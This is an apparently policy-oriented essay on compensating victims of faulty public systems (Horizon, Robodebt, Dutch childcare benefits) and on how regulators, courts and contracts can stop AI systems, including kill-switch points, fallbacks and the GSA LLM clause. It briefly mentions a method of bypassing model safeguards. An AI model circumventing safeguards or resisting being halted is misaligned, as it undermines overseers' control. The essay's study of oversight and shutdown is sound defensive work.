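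Prosecutors have not yet decided whether to charge anyone over the Post Office Horizon scandal. The police are focusing on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 under caution, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The police have 135 investigators, and said in 2026 that they would need 210 to have the files ready by late 2027 or early 2028.

### The presumption that a computer works

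English prosecutors once had to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament dropped this requirement in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The change came while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

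The presumption that a computer was working properly saves time when the evidence comes from a breathalyser or a supermarket till. A subpostmaster could rebut it only with evidence of a bug, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have contained that evidence. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had asked for more data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, than they received. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

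The old rule might not have saved her. Prosecutors could often satisfy it with a certificate or a witness, and a Fujitsu engineer might well have vouched for Horizon. Changing the burden of proof would probably have helped only if the Post Office had also disclosed the known faults.

Reform appears to have stalled. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on the presumption from January to April 2025. The EWI, a body for expert witnesses, reports that the ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. This would keep courts from having to dispute every photograph, although the line may be hard to draw when a phone's software alters each picture it takes. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the exercise only as closed, so the presumption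 appears to remain in force.

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and points out that the courts have had software problems of their own. In August 2025 it emerged that the courts service had covered up a bug that caused evidence to disappear or seem lost.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. This method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need unemployment benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The government would average her A$26,000 over the whole year, treat her as having earned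 A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing, and demand money back.

Before the scheme, officials normally asked employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt, they asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips several years old, and often used averaged income if the recipients could not. The law still required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the scheme reversed the burden of proof. This worked because most people who received a demand either paid or did not know how to fight it.

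Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change its practice. An appeal might have produced a binding precedent, but the tribunal's rulings at this level were unpublished and bound nobody else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. That November the government conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought earlier in the year, and it stopped relying on averaging alone.

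Recipients, journalists and legal-aid lawyers had exposed the scheme. The Federal Court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that sum. The government agreed to refund what it had collected. The first class-action settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, added A$112 million in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

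A royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants lacked when they settled, and in 2024 their lawyers appealed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) valued the new settlement at A$548.5 million. This includes A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, more than six years after averaging ended.

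About 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People who did not register by 6 March 2026 will get none of it. If the 433,000 people with unlawful debts are the right comparison, fewer than a third claimed. An automatic payment would have reached more of them but would have been harder to match to what each person had suffered.

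The government ran Robodebt itself, so there was no supplier to pursue for the faulty method. In 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but he could not penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was still investigating six people after the government agreed to the second settlement, according to the Mansfield Courier.

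### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the tax authority could reclaim the whole allowance from a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covered €10,000. A parent who could document only €1,900 of her €2,000 share had to repay all €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, she would have repaid about €83. The authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters, often on weak evidence, and then refused them affordable repayment plans.

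A risk model helped select which applications officials checked, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020. The model made some parents more likely to be checked, but the recovery rules turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, so a fair model would have spread these debts more evenly without preventing them.

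The courts deferred to the tax authority. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, read the benefits law as requiring full repayment whatever the circumstances, and lower courts generally followed. On 23 October 2019 the Council ruled that the law allowed a proportionate approach after all. Parliament had not amended the provision, so judges could have adopted this reading years earlier. The Council acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

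In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had already advised it to compensate a group of parents, but it did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same group that year. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, a lawyer for the parents and two members of parliament gradually exposed the rest of the affair. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity. The tax authority ran the risk model itself, so here too there was no supplier to share the cost.

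The Dutch government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) describes the aim as acknowledging the injustice, compensating parents and helping families move on. About 69,500 parents applied, and officials had assessed nearly all the applications by the end of 2025. By then the state had paid over €1.7 billion. Victims received about €40,400 on average, according to official answers to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). That average implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. About 60% received exactly €30,000.

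The senate had asked how often this sum exceeded a parent's real loss. It must sometimes have been more, but checking every loss first would have kept families waiting even longer. Claims for further damages continue, and the Dutch government reports that 286 parents applied between 1 April and 1 June 2026, after the deadline.

### What stopped the harm and what paid for it

By coincidence, all three disputes reached their turning point in court within eight weeks, between 23 October and 16 December 2019. The table measures each delay from a clear warning that reached the institution or the public. Counting from earlier warnings would make the delays longer.

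| Case | Warning | Turning point in court | Delay | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Press investigation, 2009 | High Court judgment, 2019 | 10 years | About £120,000 |
| Robodebt | Government legal advice, 2014 | Government concession, 2019 | 5 years | About A$3,800, besides refunds and interest |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Council of State ruling, 2019 | 2 years | About €40,400 |

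Courts did more to change institutions' practices than to compensate victims. The Dutch ruling softened the recovery rules, and Amato's case ended averaging. Most compensation came from political decisions or from settlements governments made under political pressure. British redress schemes have paid about 30 times what the Post Office paid to settle with Bates's group. A claimant without money or allies could expect little from suing alone, and legal costs took much of what Bates's group won.

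How much a service depended on a system also affected what a court victory could achieve. Australia could stop income averaging quickly because benefits did not rely on it. Post offices cannot open without an accounting system, and Horizon was still running years after the High Court exposed its faults. The Post Office said in a contract notice that it had to extend Fujitsu's work because the replacement was late. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported another postponement in June 2026, though the Post Office has since named new suppliers. Fujitsu therefore kept earning money from Horizon while its contribution to victims' compensation remained unsettled.

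In all of these cases, the remedies came only after many people had been harmed. Australia came closest to preventing the harm because its lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme began, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so. A public register of algorithms might have revealed the averaging, but not the legal advice against it. The prospect of compensation did little to deter the people in charge, because taxpayers paid for it and many of those people had left by then.

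We cannot tell from three notorious failures how often accountability works without publicity. When a tribunal finds a fault and an agency corrects it within weeks, there is no inquiry and few people hear about it. But a win for one person can leave the faulty system in place. Some Robodebt recipients won at the tribunal as early as 2017, and the government dropped their debts but kept sending demands to everyone else.

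## Can an authority order the system stopped while people depend on it?

An order against Robodebt itself, rather than against one person's debt, would have protected everyone who received a demand. But such an order is useful only if someone has the technical means to interrupt the system, someone has the legal power to require it, and the people who rely on the system can manage while it is off. Discussion of an AI "kill switch" is mostly about the technical means, which may be the easiest of the three conditions to meet for a system that people depend on.

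Even so, an authority has to act at more than one point to stop a system. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI system that acts through other software: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the surrounding program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If a developer shuts off a fraud model that a bank uses, the bank's own program keeps running and may refuse every payment because it receives no score. Halting the system at any of the six places also does not unfreeze accounts it has already frozen.

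Legal power can be just as scattered. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a typical AI developer's internal controls from public documents. It found a named role with authority to widen a model's deployment inside the company, but none with authority to narrow it. Companies may well have such a role without disclosing it. Legal power is also not enough by itself, since the Post Office had the legal right to switch Horizon off but no other way to run its branches.

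### How often does anything stop a harmful system?

By Perez's count, nothing stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 reported AI incidents, or 80%. The incidents came from the May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance and his own judgment. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

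In the 241 cases where a system was stopped, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76, agencies ordered the stop in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32 cases.

The 80% comes from a database of harms, which will rarely include a system that an engineer switched off before it hurt anyone, so it is not the share of all faulty AI systems that keep running. The line between a stop and a late reaction is also hard to draw. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child does not, because the harm was already complete. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of cases.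 When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed, he changed five. However, he resolved doubtful cases against his own thesis, and resolving them the other way would raise the share of systems that kept running to about 86%.

His explanation of what was missing is less reliable. In 632 of the 972 cases, a stop was possible but nobody had put the means in place. He attributes 506 of these to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology. But one of his rules automatically assigned deepfakes and similar content to the legal category, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Where the harm was physical, technology was what was missing in 80% of cases.

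In the other 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Some may have held back because too many people relied on it, while others may not have noticed or cared about the harm. The classification does not separate these reasons, so it does not show how often dependence keeps a harmful system running.

### Injunctions and the balance of harms

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can punish disobedience as contempt. To get one before trial in an American federal court, a claimant must show, under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), that she will probably win, that she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. English courts weigh similar matters, which they call the "balance of convenience".

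People's dependence on a system weighs against a claimant who asks a court to stop it, because the court considers the hardship to each side and the public interest. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted limits on naval sonar training that could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that even if the injury was irreparable, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly holds up 2,000 payments a month, and the agency cannot issue its other 300,000 payments without it. A judge would almost certainly refuse to switch the tool off, because that would leave 300,000 families unpaid to protect 2,000. She might instead order the agency to release the held payments or have staff check each one.

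This gives an operator without a fallback a better defence than one with a fallback, because it can truthfully say that a stop would be a disaster. American courts give less weight to hardship that a party has brought on itself, but the 300,000 families did not choose to go without a fallback, and a judge cannot ignore them to punish the agency. The duty to have a fallback therefore has to be in place before a dispute begins.

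Claimants also face a financial obstacle, because federal courts ordinarily require them to put up security for the defendant's losses in case the injunction proves wrong. Judges can set a low sum, but no ordinary claimant could cover the cost of halting a payment system.

### When a regulator gives the order

Regulators can often act first and defend the order in court later. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could land. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. The 2023 recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature consisted of a software update, and every car stayed on the road. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, but there was no spare fleet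 to replace two million cars. Regulators may be more willing to stop systems that people can replace, but two cases are weak evidence for this, and the dangers also differed.

Courts can also block a regulator's order to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a district court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt of court.

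A regulator that suspended every use of an AI model because of one failure would face the same objection. It would have a better answer than the department had, because copies of a model are identical, unlike rigs. But the software and staff around each copy vary, so an operator could still argue that its own use was safe.

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can restrict a system's availability, withdraw it from the market, or recall it, which can include disabling systems that operators already have. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act must tell the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not, the authority must act itself. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose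 model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. Perez points out that the button is for the operator's staff and that no public authority has the power to press it. Operators must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but the EU has postponed most high-risk duties. Even once those duties apply, they will mostly not cover fraud detection, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission could still act against a general-purpose model that a bank's fraud software runs on, but that would affect every other customer of the model.

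Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. A hospital that could not treat patients without the system would presumably claim good cause. The United States has no AI-specific power to halt a running system, apart from any suspension rights the government writes into its own contracts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power. It would also direct the Secretary to consider requiring operators to be able to switch to a backup or an earlier version.

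### What finance already requires

Financial regulators have gone further than most in planning for the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must be documented and tested, identify alternatives, and allow the bank to leave the supplier without disrupting customers. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. Banks must also test their continuity plans, including the switch to backup systems, at least once a year.

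DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. European supervisors can inspect a designated supplier, demand information and make recommendations, but they cannot order it to stop. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to suspend or stop using its service. They must first consider whether this would endanger the banks' operations, and must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. The banks' dependence therefore weighs against the order here too, but the law has already required them to reduce that dependence.

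An exit plan may take months to carry out, which is no use if a model has to go off this afternoon.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. It comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 (HM Treasury, 2024). The Treasury designates these suppliers, generally on the regulators' recommendation, and can remove a designation (Bank of England, *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*). Designated suppliers face scenario tests, incident reporting and reviews by outside experts. Banks remain responsible for whatever they outsource (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The regulators' rules also require a supplier to prepare for an orderly end to its service, whatever the reason.

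The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names them as European or British companies belonging to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. More should follow on a rolling basis, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The EU's first list, from November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the same four groups and others such as IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight* reports that British and EU regulators have since agreed to share information about the suppliers they oversee.

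These lists include AI developers only if the term covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build models and sell access to them through their cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic are neither on the EU's first list nor among Britain's first four. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July designations covered the cloud providers. A bank that rents a model through a designated cloud company may therefore bring it under the regulators' oversight, but renting the same model directly from its developer does not.

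### A duty to keep a minimum service going

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a defined minimum service whenever an AI system is interrupted. Each sector's rules would set the minimum, which would be enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. He writes that no existing continuity law imposes such a duty, but the laws he cites are American rules for health data, power grids and banks. European financial rules come closer to such a duty than he acknowledges. Besides DORA, British rules have since March 2025 required financial firms to keep disruption to their important services within a maximum tolerable level. These rules don't specifically require firms to rehearse losing an AI model because a regulator has ordered it stopped.

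In an invented example, a bank handles 4 million card payments a day, and an update makes its approval model wrongly refuse 1% of them, mostly from customers with foreign addresses. The regulator wants the model taken offline.

| What happens after the order | Payments wrongly refused per day | Extra fraud per day |
|---|---|---|
| No order: the faulty model stays on | 40,000 | None |
| Model off, every payment refused | About 4 million | None |
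| Model off, every payment approved | None | £2 million, rising as criminals notice |
| Model off, previous version on | 16,000 | £100,000 |

The regulator has the same legal power to order the faulty model stopped whether or not the bank has a fallback. Without one, stopping the model would mean either closing the bank's card service or leaving it open to fraud, so the regulator will probably leave the model on. If the bank can switch back to the previous version, the order prevents 24,000 wrongful refusals a day, at a cost of about £4 in fraud for each.

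The previous version has to be ready to run, with its data feeds still connected. If the bank rents the model, the contract must stop the developer from retiring the old version too soon. Someone must also have checked that the old version does not share the fault, which it will if the error lies in the data and not in the update. Card networks offer another fallback, called stand-in processing, in which the network approves or refuses payments by preset rules when a bank's system is down. Since 2020 Visa has offered a form of this service that uses deep learning to predict the bank's decision, so the fallback may also be an AI system.

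The bank also needs staff to release frozen accounts and check large transfers, though they cannot review a card payment while a customer waits at the till. If 200 reviewers each handle 100 cases a day and 60,000 cases are waiting, clearing them takes three days even if no new ones arrive. The bank therefore needs a priority list, agreed beforehand, that puts wages, rent, benefits and medicines ahead of other payments. It might also approve small purchases automatically up to a daily limit, which caps the fraud.

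Finally, staff need to have rehearsed the handover, because something may depend on the running system without anyone having noticed. In July 2013 firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. At the bank, the same fraud score might also control the release of salary payments, which a rehearsal could reveal. The plan should also state what evidence would allow the model back into use. Before Anthropic restored the models it had withdrawn in June 2026, it trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had objected to.

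The bank would probably not pay for a fallback unless the law required it. If a fallback costs £3 million a year, and a stop order comes once in ten years, the bank may lose money by having one. Suppose a stop without a fallback would cost the bank £10 million and customers and shops £50 million. The bank would be spending £3 million a year to avoid an expected loss of £1 million a year, although the expected loss to everyone together is £6 million a year. A legal duty would make the bank pay, and the bank would pass much of the cost on to its customers, whom the fallback also protects. The developer would charge for keeping an old version available. If the stop order turns out to be a mistake, the bank will usually bear that loss too, because British financial regulators are generally immune from damages claims unless they acted in bad faith.

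### Does a fallback still work when nobody uses it?

Critics can object that spare capacity is wasted in every year without an emergency and may not work when one comes. Reviewers lose their skills without practice, an old fraud model gets worse as criminals change their methods, and the phone numbers in the plan go out of date. The bank could then spend £3 million a year on a fallback that would fail when needed, which is arguably worse than having none because the regulator would be relying on it.

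The usual reply is to run periodic drills, which also make some use of the idle capacity. The bank could send 5% of its payments through the previous version for one day each month. At the rates above, each drill would cost about £5,000 in extra fraud and would show whether the old model still worked. To test whether it could handle the full load, the bank would occasionally have to switch all payments to it on a busy day. Reviewers could spend part of each month on real cases. If the old version performed badly, the bank would have to pay to retrain it or replace it with simpler rules.

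Some evidence suggests that preparation changes what people do. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a Boston-area station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes, though the first death had also been in the news by then.

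Airline pilots are a less encouraging case. They train for the go-around, in which they abandon a landing and try again. Their rules require one when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Drills can keep a fallback in working order, but someone still has to decide to use it, and carrying on is easy when most unstable approaches end in a safe landing. A regulator may be similarly tempted to leave a faulty payment model running if it gets 99% of its decisions right. Setting in advance the error rate at which the bank must switch to its fallback would help, as would having the regulator's own staff take part in the drills.

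## What can a public buyer require by contract?

A bank or public agency can keep an old version of a model as a fallback only if its contract gives it that right. The best time to ask is before signing, when the supplier wants the sale and the buyer can still go to a competitor. Michigan did not use this bargaining power when it contracted for its benefits system, Bridges, and later could not credibly threaten to leave its supplier. A contract term can also be enforced without proof of harm, whereas liability starts much later, after someone has suffered harm, found a lawyer and won. For example, a supplier that must give 30 days' notice of a new model, and gives none, is in breach even if the new model works well.

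A large buyer's terms may also reach a supplier's other customers, because maintaining one version of a product may be cheaper than maintaining two. There is some evidence for this from construction. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that where Californian cities required green certification for their own buildings, private developers in those cities also adopted it more often, and local suppliers invested in the expertise. But an AI company can build a separate version for government, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and its other customers may then gain nothing.

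### The American clause and the orders behind it

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which much of the US government buys goods and services. On 28 September 2026, it issued clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", in memo RGO-2026-01. The clause took effect on 19 October. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Koses, the agency's senior procurement executive, signed the memo. GSA used a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that contracting officers (the officials who sign and manage contracts) can apply at once. GSA can also rescind the deviation with little formal process, although it has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

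Two strands of policy led to the clause, one of which concerns politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued a memo with instructions for applying the order. The memo requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Agencies must also obtain enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complies, as Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies.

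The other strand concerns dependence. Two earlier budget-office memoranda cover how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22), and the second directs them to avoid being locked in to one vendor. The law firm Bradley (2026) notes that M-25-22 directs all agencies, not only GSA, to adopt similar requirements.

### What a supplier has to do

The clause applies only if a purchase meets two conditions, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, must be a "material feature" of the system the government is buying, and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it. A tool that summarises benefit appeals for caseworkers would meet both conditions. The clause does not apply if the supplier uses an LLM only for its own back-office work, or if the LLM is incidental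 to what the government is buying, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

Where the clause applies, the supplier must give the agency "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, if a system looks up documents or works in several steps, staff must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded, both on screen and in a machine-readable audit trail. A caseworker could then discover that the tool had opened the wrong claimant's file. But if the tool opens the right file and misreads it, the record may look normal. The clause sensibly does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, since nobody can yet supply a reliable one.

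The clause also sets deadlines for telling the agency when something changes or goes wrong. Most of the deadlines below come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and the seven-day deadline comes from FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Event | When the supplier must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| Adding or replacing a model, or another material change | 30 calendar days beforehand |
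| The developer announces that it will retire a model | Within 5 business days of that announcement |
| A material change makes the system noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| A security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until resolved |

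The shortest deadlines mostly protect the government's data. If an update caused the appeals tool to omit medical evidence from its summaries, claimants could lose their benefits, but the supplier would probably have to report the change only if it considered it material, and would then have seven days to do so. The clause counts a model's outputs as government data, so the agency could argue that false summaries damage the data's "integrity", although in security work that word usually refers to tampering.

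When the contract ends, the supplier must help the agency export its data in open or standard formats and must not obstruct a move to another service. It must then permanently delete the data and anything it customised for the government, including backups and fine-tuned model weights (the numbers that further training has adjusted), unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but it could destroy records that a wrongly refused claimant would need to prove her case. The subpostmasters in the Horizon affair struggled for years to get such records. Legal 500 advises suppliers to resolve conflicts between deletion and record-keeping rules in advance, and an agency has at least as much reason to do so.

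The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend its use of the model at any time, so an agency doesn't need an injunction to stop using a tool. The agency would still need another way to process its appeals that day.

If the government ends an order because the supplier failed to perform, the supplier must help pay to take the system out of service. GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected order.

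### What the comments changed

GSA's first draft, published on 6 March 2026, was much harsher on suppliers. It prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities" and required an irrevocable licence to use a system for any lawful government purpose. According to LexBlog, the draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of a company's own policies. A similar issue was at the centre of the government's dispute with Anthropic, which went to court.

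The second draft, of 17 June, dropped the ban on foreign components and the sweeping licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions, including a cap on decommissioning liability, protection for trade secrets, and a requirement that the government give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending its contract for cause. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership. The ban would probably have undermined the government's own policy on lock-in, because an agency with fewer permitted models depends more on the one it has.

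Under the final clause, suppliers must use systems developed and run in the United States as much as they can, and must disclose whether anyone altered a model at a foreign government's request. They need not apply the rules on origin and foreign control to a "fully open" model, whose makers publish its code and training data as well as its weights. A model whose makers publish only the weights is not exempt. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had all objected to the June draft, partly because it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), and the exemption for fully open models gives them part of what they wanted.

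The rules on political neutrality changed more. The June draft required suppliers to ensure that a model was truthful and free of "ideological dogmas", and barred them from introducing partisan bias through training data or instructions. No supplier could guarantee this, because people disagree about what counts as partisan, and a model's answers vary with the wording of the question. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledgement of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.

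The civil-society groups Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn had also attacked the June wording in a joint letter. When the final version appeared, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The relief may be slightly premature. The clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but suppliers must still produce documents and testing methods tied to them on request, and the executive order remains in force. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

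A change in the government's favor strengthens her worry. The June draft let an agency suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". GSA removed that limit, so an official who dislikes a model's answers no longer has to identify a performance problem before suspending it. This discretion is useful when a system is failing and nobody yet knows why, but it would be safer if the agency had to record its reasons and publish the test that the model failed.

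### The European model clauses

In the EU, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses for buying AI in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are voluntary. Buyers attach them to a contract that already covers price, intellectual property and liability, so they contain nothing comparable to GSA's decommissioning cap.

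They do more for the people a system affects. The full version closely follows the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The supplier must also help the public body explain to individuals how the system contributed to a decision about them, and submit to audits. These terms would help a woman whose benefits stopped more than a 72-hour notice of a data breach would. But she is not a party to the contract, so she would normally have to rely on the public body to enforce it.

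A city that uses the clauses now can bind its supplier to many of the Act's postponed high-risk duties before they take effect. But the clauses are optional, so a supplier with few competitors can refuse to sign. GSA's clause is mandatory for the purchases it covers and overrides a supplier's standard terms, which matters when those terms let a developer change its model at any time.

### Leaving one contract

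In October 2026, GSA expanded a deal through which federal agencies buy Anthropic's Claude. The new terms replace introductory per-user prices with usage charges at a 40% discount, according to MeriTalk (2026). An agency that had built its work around the introductory price would want to know how much leaving would cost.

Suppose such an agency uses Claude to summarise benefit appeals under an $8 million order that includes the new clause, and finds that the summaries often omit medical evidence. The figures below are invented.

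| Cost to the agency of leaving | Without the clause | With the clause | With the clause, after ending the order for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting and converting data | $4m | $1m | $1m |
| Rebuilding links to other software | $5m | $3m | $3m |
| Redoing customisation | $3m | $2m | $2m |
| Testing the replacement | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Retraining staff | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| Decommissioning | $3m | $3m | $1m |
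| **Total** | **$21m** | **$15m** | **$13m** |

The largest saving comes from standard formats, because nobody has to work out how the old supplier stored the agency's files. Documented interfaces make it easier to connect the next product. The agency can keep the examples it used to customise the model, but it must fine-tune the replacement from scratch, because fine-tuned weights work only with the model they came from. If the agency ends the order for cause, the supplier pays $2 million of the decommissioning bill, which is 25% of $8 million.

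If the bad summaries cost the agency $4.5 million a year, and it would otherwise keep the tool for four more years, staying costs it $18 million. Leaving costs $21 million without the exit terms, so the agency leaves only if the contract includes them. The saving from the cap doesn't change this decision, but it would if staying cost $14 million.

Testing and retraining still cost $6 million, and that cost grows as staff get out of practice at reading appeals themselves. The cap also doesn't account well for dependence, because it is based on the price of the order rather than how hard it is to leave. Another GSA deal announced that month offers agencies pilot projects for $1 each. If an office came to depend on a pilot before anyone signed a larger order, the supplier would pay at most 25 cents toward decommissioning.

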